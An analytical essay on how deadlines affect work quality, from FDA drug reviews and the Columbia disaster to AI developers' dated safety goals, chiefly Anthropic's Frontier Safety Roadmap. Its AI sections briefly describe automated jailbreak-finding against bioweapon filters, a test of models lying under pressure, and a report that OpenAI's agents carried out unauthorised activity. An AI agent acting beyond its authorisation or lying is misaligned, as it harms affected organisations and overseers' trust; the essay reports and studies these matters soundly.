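Until 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no deadline for reviewing a new drug, and drug companies and patients' groups thought it took too long. Congress then passed a law that had companies pay fees towards the cost of reviews and the FDA work to a timetable. The timetable allowed 12 months to review an ordinary drug, cut to 10 in 1997, and six months for a drug that promised a significant advance. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. No law forces the FDA to meet a particular deadline. But it promises to decide 90 percent of applications on time, and tens of millions of dollars in fees could depend on its record.

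In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested whether the deadlines affected safety. They compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They checked which drugs later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. In the original figures, 14 percent of the near-deadline drugs had one of these problems, compared with 3 percent of the others.

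FDA officials replied that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter accepted the corrections in July 2008 but said the FDA's own records also had errors, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. FiercePharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* reports the new results, which also included more recent data. Severe safety problems occurred in 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, compared with 5 percent of 226 others.

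Those percentages come to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it depends on so few cases that the dispute over individual records matters. If three of the 13 drugs belonged in the other group, the rates would be about 12 and 6 percent, a difference that could plausibly arise by chance.

A later study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), first examined the timing of approvals for 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still awaiting a decision was eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month the likelihood had fallen nearly twelvefold. Nothing similar happened before the deadlines existed. For ordinary drugs, approvals peaked in month 12 under the original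 deadline and in month 10 after Congress shortened it. This shift leaves little doubt that the deadline caused the peak.

The evidence on safety is less certain. Among 337 drugs, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high for those approved in the last two months before a deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. The standard errors imply 95 percent intervals of roughly 1.2 to 9 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. These drugs also had more safety alerts. Manufacturers discontinued some of the drugs' dosages more often, but that difference was not statistically significant.

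Drugs that are harder to evaluate might take longer to review and also turn out to be more dangerous. Carpenter and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing drugs for the same diseases and by matching drugs on characteristics such as novelty. But their comparison group includes drugs approved well after their deadlines, and the FDA may have sent some of those applications back to the manufacturer for more data. Those drugs could be safer because the FDA had seen more evidence, and matching would not necessarily remove that difference.

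Three FDA economists and analysts, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, later also challenged the newer study in *Time Enough for Safety*. Two of them had signed the agency's 2008 reply. They reported that the study had clear errors in its data and left out obvious influences on safety. After their corrections, the link between time pressure and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. They had an interest in defending their employer, but they also knew its records well. From these studies, I am fairly confident that the deadlines affected the timing of FDA drug approvals, but only moderately confident that they made the approvals worse.

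Deadlines could plausibly make drug reviews worse. Near the end of a review, reviewers settle the wording of the drug's label, including its warnings and which patients should avoid it. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried that they had too little time to debate applications, and inspectors described a "rush to finalize drug labels". Carpenter and colleagues also found that the FDA consulted outside advisers less often after it began working to deadlines. A late decision is obvious immediately and can cost the agency money, whereas a bad label may go unnoticed for years or never be discovered.

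The deadlines may still have done more good than harm, since patients can also die waiting for a drug. The studies measure the problems of hurried approvals but do not weigh them against the benefits of earlier treatment.

### The December surge

Drug reviewers also hurry when no rule requires it. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators in the United States, Europe and East Asia approved 18.6 percent of their drugs in December, compared with about 8 percent if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month, in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea. Neither holiday had that effect where people do not widely celebrate it.

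No agency in the study had a formal quota for the calendar year. The FDA's financial year ends in September, so if the agency had been trying to improve its annual figures, approvals should have surged then. Cohen and colleagues think reviewers simply like to finish pending work before a natural break.

The December drugs later drew about 20 percent more adverse-effect reports than comparable drugs. The European result was clear, but the American one fell just short of the usual 5 percent significance level after adjusting for disease and year. The drugs were no more novel than others, and companies did not seem to time their applications to catch reviewers in December. When an unusually large share of a year's approvals came in December, the December drugs also had more reports per drug, which fits the idea that reviewers checked less thoroughly when they were busiest.

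Reports of adverse effects are a crude measure, because doctors and patients can report a death that the drug did not cause, and popular drugs get more reports. Controlling for the size of the US market did not change the results. If the results are correct, a date can affect careful work even when missing it brings no penalty, as long as the people doing the work care about finishing on time. Cohen and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, holding approvals made during a surge and reviewing them again in January.

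### Columbia and the date of 19 February 2004

NASA launched the shuttle Columbia on 16 January 2003. About 80 seconds into the flight, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. On 1 February the damaged shuttle broke apart as it returned to Earth, killing all seven people on board.

Columbia was on a research flight, not a trip to the International Space Station, but the station's timetable affected the whole shuttle programme. NASA planned to launch Node 2, a module that would complete the American core of the station, on 19 February 2004. The station was far over budget. In a passage of the accident report reprinted by the World Socialist Web Site (2003), investigators wrote that the White House and Congress had put NASA "on probation" and might halt construction once the core was complete if NASA could not meet its schedule within its budget. NASA's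 leaders treated an on-time launch as proof that their management worked, and dismissed doubts that the date could be met.

To meet the deadline, NASA had to launch ten shuttle flights in 16 months. Five were scheduled between October 2003 and February 2004, a workload like the one before the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. Headquarters gave managers a screen saver that counted down to the launch of Node 2.

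The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the date an "artificial requirement" that created intense pressure. Such pressure could have affected how managers responded in October 2002, when foam came off the same part of another shuttle's tank and dented a booster rocket. They asked engineers to find the cause but let launches continue in the meantime. The engineers' deadline then slipped past Columbia's planned return.

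After foam hit Columbia, engineers wanted photographs of the wing from military satellites or telescopes, but managers did not pursue the request. Treating the strike as a serious danger could have delayed the next flight to the space station.

The board concluded that NASA's commitment to February 2004 had influenced many decisions before the launch, but said only that it might have influenced how managers handled the foam. It also blamed years of tight budgets, poor communication, a weak safety organisation and a habit of treating foam strikes as a maintenance problem. Foam had fallen from that part of the tank on at least six earlier flights, the first in 1983, so managers had learned to accept the danger long before anyone chose the date.

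*NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) reports that Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who led the accident investigation board, said every manager denied there was schedule pressure, while every worker reported a lot of it. Managers had reason to deny it after an accident, and workers may have had reason to emphasize it. But both groups could also have been sincere, since people who announce a date may think of it as a goal while their subordinates take it as an order.

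A reporter asked NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, whether he felt accountable for the accident, since he had often mentioned the February date. He answered "Absolutely" but added that he was accountable for everything in the agency, according to SpaceRef's *Transcript of NASA Press Conference on the Space Shuttle Columbia* (2003). O'Keefe accepted responsibility without quite admitting that the date had caused anything.

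Node 2 reached orbit in October 2007, more than three and a half years late, and the station programme survived the delay. More time alone did not solve the foam problem. The first shuttle to fly after the accident, in July 2005, lost another large piece of foam, and NASA stopped flights for a further year.

### Climate targets that disappeared

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, traced 1,041 firms that had announced greenhouse gas emissions targets ending in 2020. Of these, 88 firms (9 percent) missed their targets, and the targets of another 320 (31 percent) disappeared. The remaining 633 (61 percent) apparently met theirs.

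When 2020 came, the financial statements of Finnair, Finland's national airline, did not mention the goal it had set for that year, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Finnair had instead set new goals of cutting emissions roughly in half by 2025 and reaching net zero by 2045. Haiti's electoral council also replaced one date with another, but people could see that no election had taken place.

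The media covered only three of the 88 firms that missed their emissions targets. Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction to the failures in share prices, the tone of media coverage, environmental ratings or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. But the same firms had received better coverage and ratings when they announced the targets. According to *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, journalists were more likely to report an outcome if the company disclosed it, which gave companies that had failed a reason not to disclose the result.

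For these companies, the penalty for breaking a promise (*C* in the earlier example) was close to zero, and the reward for making one came years before the deadline. Critics see the same weakness in a junta's promise of elections, but here it is measured across about a thousand organisations instead of a handful.

The study is a limited test of whether missed dates matter. With only 88 failures, a small fall in share prices could go undetected, and investors who followed a company closely might have expected the failure long before 2020. The pandemic also filled the news that year. It cut many companies' emissions by keeping people at home, so some of the 633 may have met their targets by luck. Others may have chosen easy targets; Richard Heede, who studies the emissions of large companies, told Columbia News Service that such commitments were often modest.

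The figures show no sign of rushed work, although the researchers did not look for it. A company that can let a target lapse unnoticed has little reason to rebuild a factory badly to meet it. Jiang and colleagues worry that targets for 2030 and 2050 will fare no better.

### The postponement of Europe's AI rules

The European Union's AI Act took effect in August 2024, but its duties start in stages. The most demanding duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include software that ranks job applicants, decides who gets a loan or helps the police, as well as AI that performs safety functions in products such as medical devices and lifts. Suppliers must assess risks, check their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Regulators can fine them up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for breaking these rules.

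The Act originally applied the duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to products from 2 August 2027. An amending law in the Digital Omnibus package moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have begun. Companies therefore had to prepare for most of the year without being certain which date applied.

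Three sets of preparations were late:

- **Technical standards.** In 2023 the European Commission asked Europe's standards organisations to write them by April 2025. They missed that date and later aimed for the end of 2026.
- **Guidance.** The Commission was supposed to explain by 2 February 2026 which systems count as high-risk, and missed its own deadline.
- **Regulators.** Many member states had not named the authorities that would enforce the Act by August 2025, as it required.

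A company can comply without following the standards, but one that follows them is legally presumed to comply. Without them, a small supplier would have to work out for itself how accurate or well documented a system must be, and might redo the work once the standards appeared.

In July 2025, more than 40 executives of European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause in the EU's AI rules. They argued that the rules were unclear and would hold Europe back. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause and no grace period, but the Commission proposed a delay that November.

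The Commission's proposal combined a condition with a deadline, much like Bougainville's referendum. The duties would start six months (twelve for products) after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, but no later than the dates that are now law. Parliament and the member states dropped the condition and kept the dates, because companies wanted to know when the rules would apply. This also prevented the Commission, which had itself been late, from deciding when the duties would start.

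Digital rights groups, trade unions and consumer organisations were among those who criticised the delay, saying people would have to wait longer for protection against harmful decisions about jobs, credit and policing. The EU's data protection authorities accepted that the missing standards were a problem, but worried about the delay's effect on fundamental rights and asked lawmakers to keep the original date for some duties. The delay also does lasting damage because most high-risk systems already on sale when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, so a later start exempts more of them.

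The stated reasons were easier to verify than Guinea-Bissau's, since anyone could see that the standards did not exist. But the Commission and several governments had helped cause the problem they cited. Employees of technology companies and consultants also sit on the committees that write the standards, and some of their employers benefit from a delay. None of this proves that anyone worked slowly on purpose, because writing standards for a new technology is hard and the committees need broad agreement.

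The people responsible for preparing missed several of their deadlines, which carried almost no penalty. Companies faced large fines for missing theirs, but lawmakers moved that deadline before it took effect. Nobody can know whether keeping it would have led companies to make their systems safer or only to produce hurried paperwork.

A deadline can hold even when preparation runs late. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began on schedule in August 2025. The code of practice explaining how to meet them had come out only three weeks earlier, more than two months late. But the Commission could not fine developers for another year, so keeping the date placed less of a burden on them.

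### When a date distorts the work

A simple calculation suggests why some of these dates mattered more than others. Suppose an inspector can approve a product today or spend another month checking it and miss the deadline. There is a 10 percent chance that the product has a dangerous fault, which the extra month would reveal. If she approves a faulty product, there is a 20 percent chance that people will trace the fault to her and blame her, in which case she loses 100. Her expected loss from approving today is therefore 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2.

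If the penalty for being late is 5, the regulator approves the product today. She would wait if the penalty were less than 2, or if her chance of being blamed for a fault rose above 50 percent, even though the danger to the public is the same in each case.

| | Who punishes lateness | How poor work comes to light | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA reviews | Congress and drug companies, through fees | Over years, as patients report harm | Approvals bunched before deadlines, possibly with more safety problems |
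| December drug approvals | Nobody formally | Over years, as patients report harm | Approvals surged, with more reported adverse effects |
| Columbia | The White House and Congress | Sometimes only when a flight fails | Managers kept flying while the cause of the foam loss was unknown |
| Climate targets due in 2020 | Almost nobody | Mainly when companies report it | Nearly a third of the targets disappeared |
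| EU high-risk AI duties | Regulators, through fines | Through inspections or complaints | Lawmakers moved the date before it applied |

The pattern to test elsewhere, including on AI developers' own safety dates, is that a date distorts work when somebody enforces it and poor quality is hard to see, but has little effect when nobody checks. The December surge does not fit neatly, because reviewers hurried without a formal penalty. Counting their wish to finish pending work as enforcement would make almost any rushed job confirm the pattern, so the surge is better treated as evidence that habit can sometimes have the same effect as a penalty.

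These cases also cannot show whether organisations rush less when their faults are easy to see, because none of them combines a strictly enforced date with faults that are immediately obvious to everyone. Investigators are more likely to study a launch date after a shuttle is lost than after ten safe flights, so official inquiries probably overstate how often deadlines do harm. There would be reason to doubt the pattern if organisations that faced real penalties for lateness, and whose mistakes were hard to detect, regularly met their deadlines without doing worse work than usual.

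## AI developers' dated safety goals and how they were met

AI developers face almost no penalty for missing a safety date, and outsiders can rarely see how well they did the work. If a date distorts work mainly when somebody enforces it, we would expect these companies to rush rarely and more often to miss a date or change what it covers. We can judge each goal by whether the developer finished on time, whether it did what it first described, and whether anyone outside the company checked.

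### OpenAI's four years for superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, set up a team to work on "superalignment", which means getting AI systems that are much smarter than people to do what people intend. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company gave itself four years to solve the core technical challenges and promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, which planned to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one and use it to align more powerful systems.

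The team published an early result, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, in December 2023. Collin Burns and colleagues trained a strong model on answers from a much weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising a system smarter than themselves. The strong model usually did better than the weaker one, but not as well as it could have if trained on correct answers.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team ten months after creating it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised computing power. OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into other teams, where alignment work continued.

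OpenAI's four-year deadline for solving alignment ends in July 2027, and the company does not seem to have withdrawn the goal or declared it met. If it did declare success, the claim would be hard to prove or disprove, because researchers have no agreed test for whether alignment has been solved. OpenAI also promised computing power for the work, but only people inside the company could measure whether it was provided. As with South Sudan's election commission, the money and equipment provided were a better early sign of whether the goal would be met than the date was.

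### The Seoul deadline

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks in time for the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Each framework would explain what level of severe risk the company would not tolerate, how it would test for such risks, and what it would do if it could not keep them below that level.

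METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted 12 published frameworks in March 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so the deadline can't have prompted them. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 all published theirs in February 2025, and Elon Musk's xAI released a draft that month. This cluster is good evidence that the deadline affected when companies acted, much as approvals cluster before the FDA's deadlines. METR's count did not include eight signatories, among them Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu.

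*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted all the best practices already in the 12 frameworks would have scored 52 percent. Most companies had neither said what level of AI capability would make them pause development nor put a number on the risk they would accept.

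The criteria are demanding, and the low scores do not show that the deadline caused hasty work, because the companies that wrote their frameworks long before it did not score above 35 percent either. More likely, scores were low because the signatories had promised a document without agreeing how good it had to be.

The eight companies that missed the deadline faced no visible penalty. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, still counted 12 companies with such frameworks in 2026, so few if any of the eight seem to have published one since. They also point out that legislators in California, New York and the European Union used the frameworks as a foundation for regulation. The companies that met the deadline therefore helped lawmakers, even though their documents were weak.

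### xAI's ninety days

The draft that xAI released on 10 February 2025 was eight pages long and applied only to models that the company was not yet developing. In it, xAI promised a revised version within three months, by 10 May.

xAI missed its 10 May 2025 deadline for a finished safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group tracking the Seoul promises, pointed this out, and TechCrunch reported it. In July xAI released Grok 4, then its most capable model, still without a finished framework. The company published one on 20 August, 102 days late.

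The finished version covered current models and set numerical limits, so it was more than a token update. Some of the limits were lax. For the risk of losing control of a model, xAI relied on a test of whether models lie under pressure, and it would accept any rate of dishonesty below 50%. Grok 4 had already been on sale for six weeks when xAI finished this version, so missing the date meant that users got the model before xAI had said what level of risk it would accept.

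Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so a company that let its framework lapse now would be violating state law as well as its own commitment.

### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a much fuller record. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, and dropped an earlier promise to pause if it could not keep those risks acceptably low. The new policy introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, protection against misuse, alignment and public policy, nearly all of them dated.

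Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) explains that many of the goals need several departments to work together. The company hopes that stating them in public will be a "forcing function" that makes people coordinate and prioritize the work. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) admits that such work can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. Anthropic also hopes that other developers will publish goals of their own.

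Anthropic says its policy has worked as a forcing function before, citing its ASL-3 protections against weapons misuse and model theft. But Anthropic had promised to have those protections ready before its models reached a certain level of ability, whenever that happened. Its main example of success is therefore weak evidence for using dates.

The roadmap goals are "not hard commitments", and Anthropic grades its own progress on them. It says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot meet that goal. Its Risk Reports, published every three to six months, must discuss changes to the roadmap and any missed goals. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed the main procedures in its policy, but does not review the results. A Risk Report needs a full outside review only if it covers an extremely capable model and omits information a safety researcher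 would need, or if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

The public roadmap leaves out trade secrets and details of current protections that could help attackers. All full-time employees, the board and the trust get the complete text, so staff can notice if a public grade is too generous. Outsiders have to rely on what Anthropic tells them.

Seven goals were no longer on the roadmap by early December 2026. The dates below come from the roadmap's update log and from Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive that keeps the original wording.

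| Goal | First date | Later date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | None | Two projects under way by 2 April |
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | None | Finished on 29 March, with no new dated goal |
| Plan a highly secure research environment (Phase 1) | 15 May 2026 | 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved", without a focus on physical controls |
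| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | None | Published in June |
| Build a prototype that traces outputs to a particular model | 30 September 2026 | None | Built, under a less ambitious name |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | None | Partly done, and retired on 19 October |
| Automate red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | None | Finished on 6 October 2026 |

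Anthropic met the original date, to within a day, for five of the seven goals. The first two were easy because they required only choosing some projects and writing a report, and the company had said it was highly confident of meeting both. The archive makes it harder to change a goal without anyone noticing. The June copy of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) matches the archive except for one wrong date, which Anthropic corrected in July and noted in the log.

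### The goal that moved and the goal that ended

Anthropic wanted to learn what its work would look like under extreme security, with isolated networks, tightly limited remote connections and matching physical controls. Phase 1 was to list the necessary components and make a preliminary estimate of costs and timelines. On 5 May 2026, the company postponed the Phase 1 deadline from 15 May to 30 September. It said it had shifted people to "Leveling up across the board", a broad programme of security improvements due in July 2027, because that would do more for safety.

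Anthropic had moved people from a task due in ten days to one due in almost 14 months. If its explanation is accurate, it did not prioritize the task with the nearer deadline. That was probably sensible, but it is a reason to doubt that the deadline had much influence. There is also no sign that the team rushed Phase 1 to meet the original deadline.

In October Anthropic reported that it had made the inventory, built prototype environments and started using some of the controls. Outsiders cannot tell how good the inventory is. The company had not focused on physical controls, "in favor of other work". Phase 1 strictly required only the inventory and the estimates, so the prototypes went beyond what Anthropic had promised. For the same reason, the lack of focus on physical controls was not a clear failure, though it fell short of what the wider project had described.

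The tracing prototype is similarly ambiguous. The goal was "provable inference", a way to prove that an output came from a particular set of model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). This would help reveal whether an attacker had secretly altered a model. Anthropic reports that its prototype runs on real traffic and that related work has already caught one harmless error. It now calls the project "inference verification", which also covers methods that fall short of proof, because it thinks the original term was narrower than necessary.

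Some Anthropic customers pay for a service that keeps no record of what they do, which makes misuse harder to detect. The company finished its internal report on data retention on time, and on 5 May, within the six weeks it had allowed itself, it announced that it would not set a further goal. It said that it was starting a major project on the subject, but that other internal processes would keep the work moving well enough without a date.

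The detailed wording of the original goal allowed this, although Anthropic had written in the goal's summary that it would "set new Frontier Safety Roadmap goals" based on the report. Outsiders could have checked a new public date, but they cannot see the internal processes Anthropic used instead. The company may still be right that a date would have added nothing.

### Red-teaming and the constitution

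The strongest result was in red-teaming, which means attacking one's own safeguards to find flaws. Anthropic pays outsiders for finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get past the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical or biological weapons. Its goal was to develop an internal method that found them at least as well as all those participants combined. Anthropic was only moderately confident of succeeding because this was a research problem.

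An automated system was tested on all 24 combinations of eight questions from the bounty programme and three generations of filters. It beat the best human submission in 23 and equalled it in the other. It took one or two days, while the human contests had taken weeks or months. Anthropic declared the goal complete 87 days early.

That is hard to reconcile with the idea that dates produce shoddy last-minute work. Still, the test did not fully match the original goal. It covered filters for biological weapons, while the goal had also mentioned chemical weapons. Beating the best entry on each question is also not quite the same as matching all the entries together, since a hundred weaker jailbreaks might reveal more kinds of flaw than one excellent one. Anthropic judged the result itself and has promised a longer account, but gave no date for it.

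Anthropic did less well on its goal for Claude's constitution, a public document that describes the character and principles it wants Claude to have. By 1 October 2026 the company aimed to check a sample of its training data against the document, test its models' behaviour systematically, and thoroughly challenge its own arguments that the models were safe. It also promised to keep the public text current.

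In July Anthropic changed that last promise, which had given it 90 days to update the public text after any relevant internal change. Under the new wording, the 90 days start only when the company deploys a model trained on the changed version. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it allows the internal and public texts to differ for longer.

On 19 October, 18 days after the deadline, Anthropic retired the goal. It had kept the public text current and was using interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, in all its recent assessments. But it had not challenged its safety arguments as much as it had intended. It had also stopped the routine checks of training data because they had found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That could mean the data were fine or the checks were too weak to find problems.

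Anthropic had been only moderately confident about the training-data checks. It had been highly confident about the parts of its model assessments that did not involve interpretability, which seem to include challenging its safety arguments. But it had admitted that its exercises so far were too limited to count as thorough. The archive lists the goal as "retired" rather than missed. The company says it is still thinking about which goals are useful for alignment, and the alignment section of its roadmap has had no dated goal since October.

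### Who could check

| Promise | On time | As first described | Checked by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's superalignment goal | Not due until July 2027 | No, OpenAI dissolved the team | No |
| Seoul frameworks | 12 of 20 companies by March 2025 | Roughly, but with low scores for quality | Yes |
| xAI's revised framework | No, 102 days late | Yes, with some lax limits | Yes |
| Anthropic's security projects started | Within a day | Yes | No |
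| Anthropic's data retention report | Yes | Yes, by the detailed wording | No |
| Anthropic's Phase 1 | No, 138 days after the first date | Mostly | No |
| Anthropic's policy proposals | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Anthropic's tracing prototype | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Anthropic's automated red-teaming | Yes, 87 days early | Mostly | No |
| Anthropic's constitution goal | Only in part | No | In part, through published assessments |

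Outsiders could check little beyond the public documents. Anthropic's policy proposals are the clearest example. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described them on 10 June, three weeks before they were due, but Anthropic did not mark the goal as met until 8 July. The goal was to manage AI risks globally, whereas Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) mainly addresses the US federal government. Outsiders can compare the two texts and judge how much this difference matters.

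Publishing the details of security work could help attackers, so Anthropic gives selected outsiders access instead. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team was starting to work with access similar to an employee's. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company computers and office space, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public.

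Critics object that the developers choose their own evaluators and that, as Reuters had reported, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi praises the commitment but thinks the companies are protecting their intellectual property by giving less access than they promised.

After seeing internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Outsiders without that access could not have worked this out. An evaluator with it could presumably also judge the quality of the Phase 1 inventory. Anthropic cited no such check when it graded its goals in October, a few days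 after METR's access began.

### The goals still open

Anthropic added two policy goals in October. The first is to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support evaluators who work inside AI companies, covering their funding, access and independence. The second is to publish, by 15 January 2027, either a framework for controlling the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against publishing one. The second goal is very hard to miss because the explanation alone would meet it.

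Neither date had arrived by early December, and no separate proposal on either subject seems to have appeared. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published by Anthropic's chief executive on 30 November, includes both embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of development among five principles for legislation. Amodei called the essay "an early outline", so it reads more like a preview than the finished work. Anthropic may still count it towards these goals, as it counted the June framework towards its July goal.

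The December proposal will be useful if it settles questions that Anthropic has left open. When Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture in September, it acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. An evaluator that depends on money from the company it evaluates has a reason to be lenient, so a proposal that avoided funding would meet the date without solving the main problem.

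Two harder goals are due on 1 January 2027. One is a system that investigates suspected cyber attacks through Claude with little or no human help. The other is a central record of all critical AI development at Anthropic, which AI would search for signs of sabotage or theft. Anthropic wants most of the roadmap finished by the start of 2027 because it sees a danger that its systems might be able to automate the work of large research teams as early as then.

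Anthropic's broad security programme is due in July 2027, and in October the company expanded it to include the physical security of its data centres. By November the company had decided that its security and alignment were not yet good enough for its next model, so it postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said he would extend the delay if safety had not improved enough by then. The company moved this commercial date to fit the safety work, but it had not visibly done so to meet any of the dates in its roadmap.

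Outsiders also have trouble checking this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, and that the company alone decides when the work is good enough. But it also reports that in the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October, Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. A false statement there could bring legal penalties, so the delay was probably real. A false grade on the roadmap carries no such penalty unless investors or regulators come to rely on it.

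## Whether AI developers are like interim governments

OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most of the work people do, "must be democratically governed". For now, people inside OpenAI decide whether to scale up, pause or release its systems. An interim government that promises elections takes a similar position, since it accepts that the public should decide but makes the decisions itself in the meantime.

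### What they have in common

The public did not elect the managers of AI companies, but the companies' products can affect people who never bought them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by October 2026 OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

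Developers also set their own dates and can change them. General Inta-a moved Guinea-Bissau's election by decree, and Anthropic moved the deadline for one of its security goals by updating a web page, both without needing permission from the people the delay might harm.

Outsiders have to guess at the motives behind such promises. A company may publish a safety goal because it means to do the work, wants to look responsible, or hopes to discourage regulation. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could promise minimum staffing or investment for its roadmap goals. That promise would be more expensive for a company that did not intend to do the work, but someone would still have to check that the company kept it, and outsiders could not check OpenAI's promise of computing power for superalignment.

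### A promise without a handover

An interim government asks people to put up with it for a limited time. Anthropic's roadmap sets no date for someone else to take over decisions about its Claude models. If the company meets every goal, it will have better safeguards and as much power as before, so the argument that people can accept unelected rule because it will soon end doesn't apply. Meeting its safety goals on time can show that a company is competent and keeps its word, but it doesn't give the company the right to decide how much danger other people should live with.

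One objection is that companies do not need a mandate. Nobody elects a drug company's managers either, and its right to sell medicines comes from laws that elected legislators passed. On this view, an AI developer is an ordinary business, and people who dislike the risks it takes should complain to their legislators. This is a good answer where the law already covers the danger but a weaker one where legislators have not yet addressed it, and the developers partly agree. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to report publicly on their progress towards AI that improves itself. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to push harder for regulation.

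Customers can switch to another developer and employees can resign, whereas most citizens of Mali cannot easily leave the country. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, several senior people had recently left, including its heads of ethics and safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Losing skilled staff adds to the harm a developer suffers if it breaks a promise, which is *C* in the notation used earlier for an interim ruler. But people harmed by a model they don't use have no such way to respond.

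Competition matters even more. A developer that delays a model may lose customers to a rival, but Guinea-Bissau's junta does not lose territory to a faster government when it delays an election. A junta therefore has a reason to judge its country unready, which keeps it in power, while a developer has a reason to judge its model ready, which lets it start selling. Outsiders should usually trust a developer more than a junta when it says "not ready" and less when it says "ready". But a developer might also call a model too dangerous to release as a way to advertise its power, or to avoid admitting that it was disappointing.

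An early election can start a war, but finishing safety work early does harm only if the work is superficial, so the statistics on post-war elections are no reason to prefer later dates for safety goals. Drug reviews are a closer comparison because faults in them may also stay hidden for years.

### Safety, release and capability dates

AI developers also set dates for releasing products and for making their models more capable. These create different pressures.

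| Kind of date | Example | Who wants the developer to meet it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Anthropic's roadmap goals | Mainly its own safety staff and outside critics | The developer counts a narrower or superficial version as finished |
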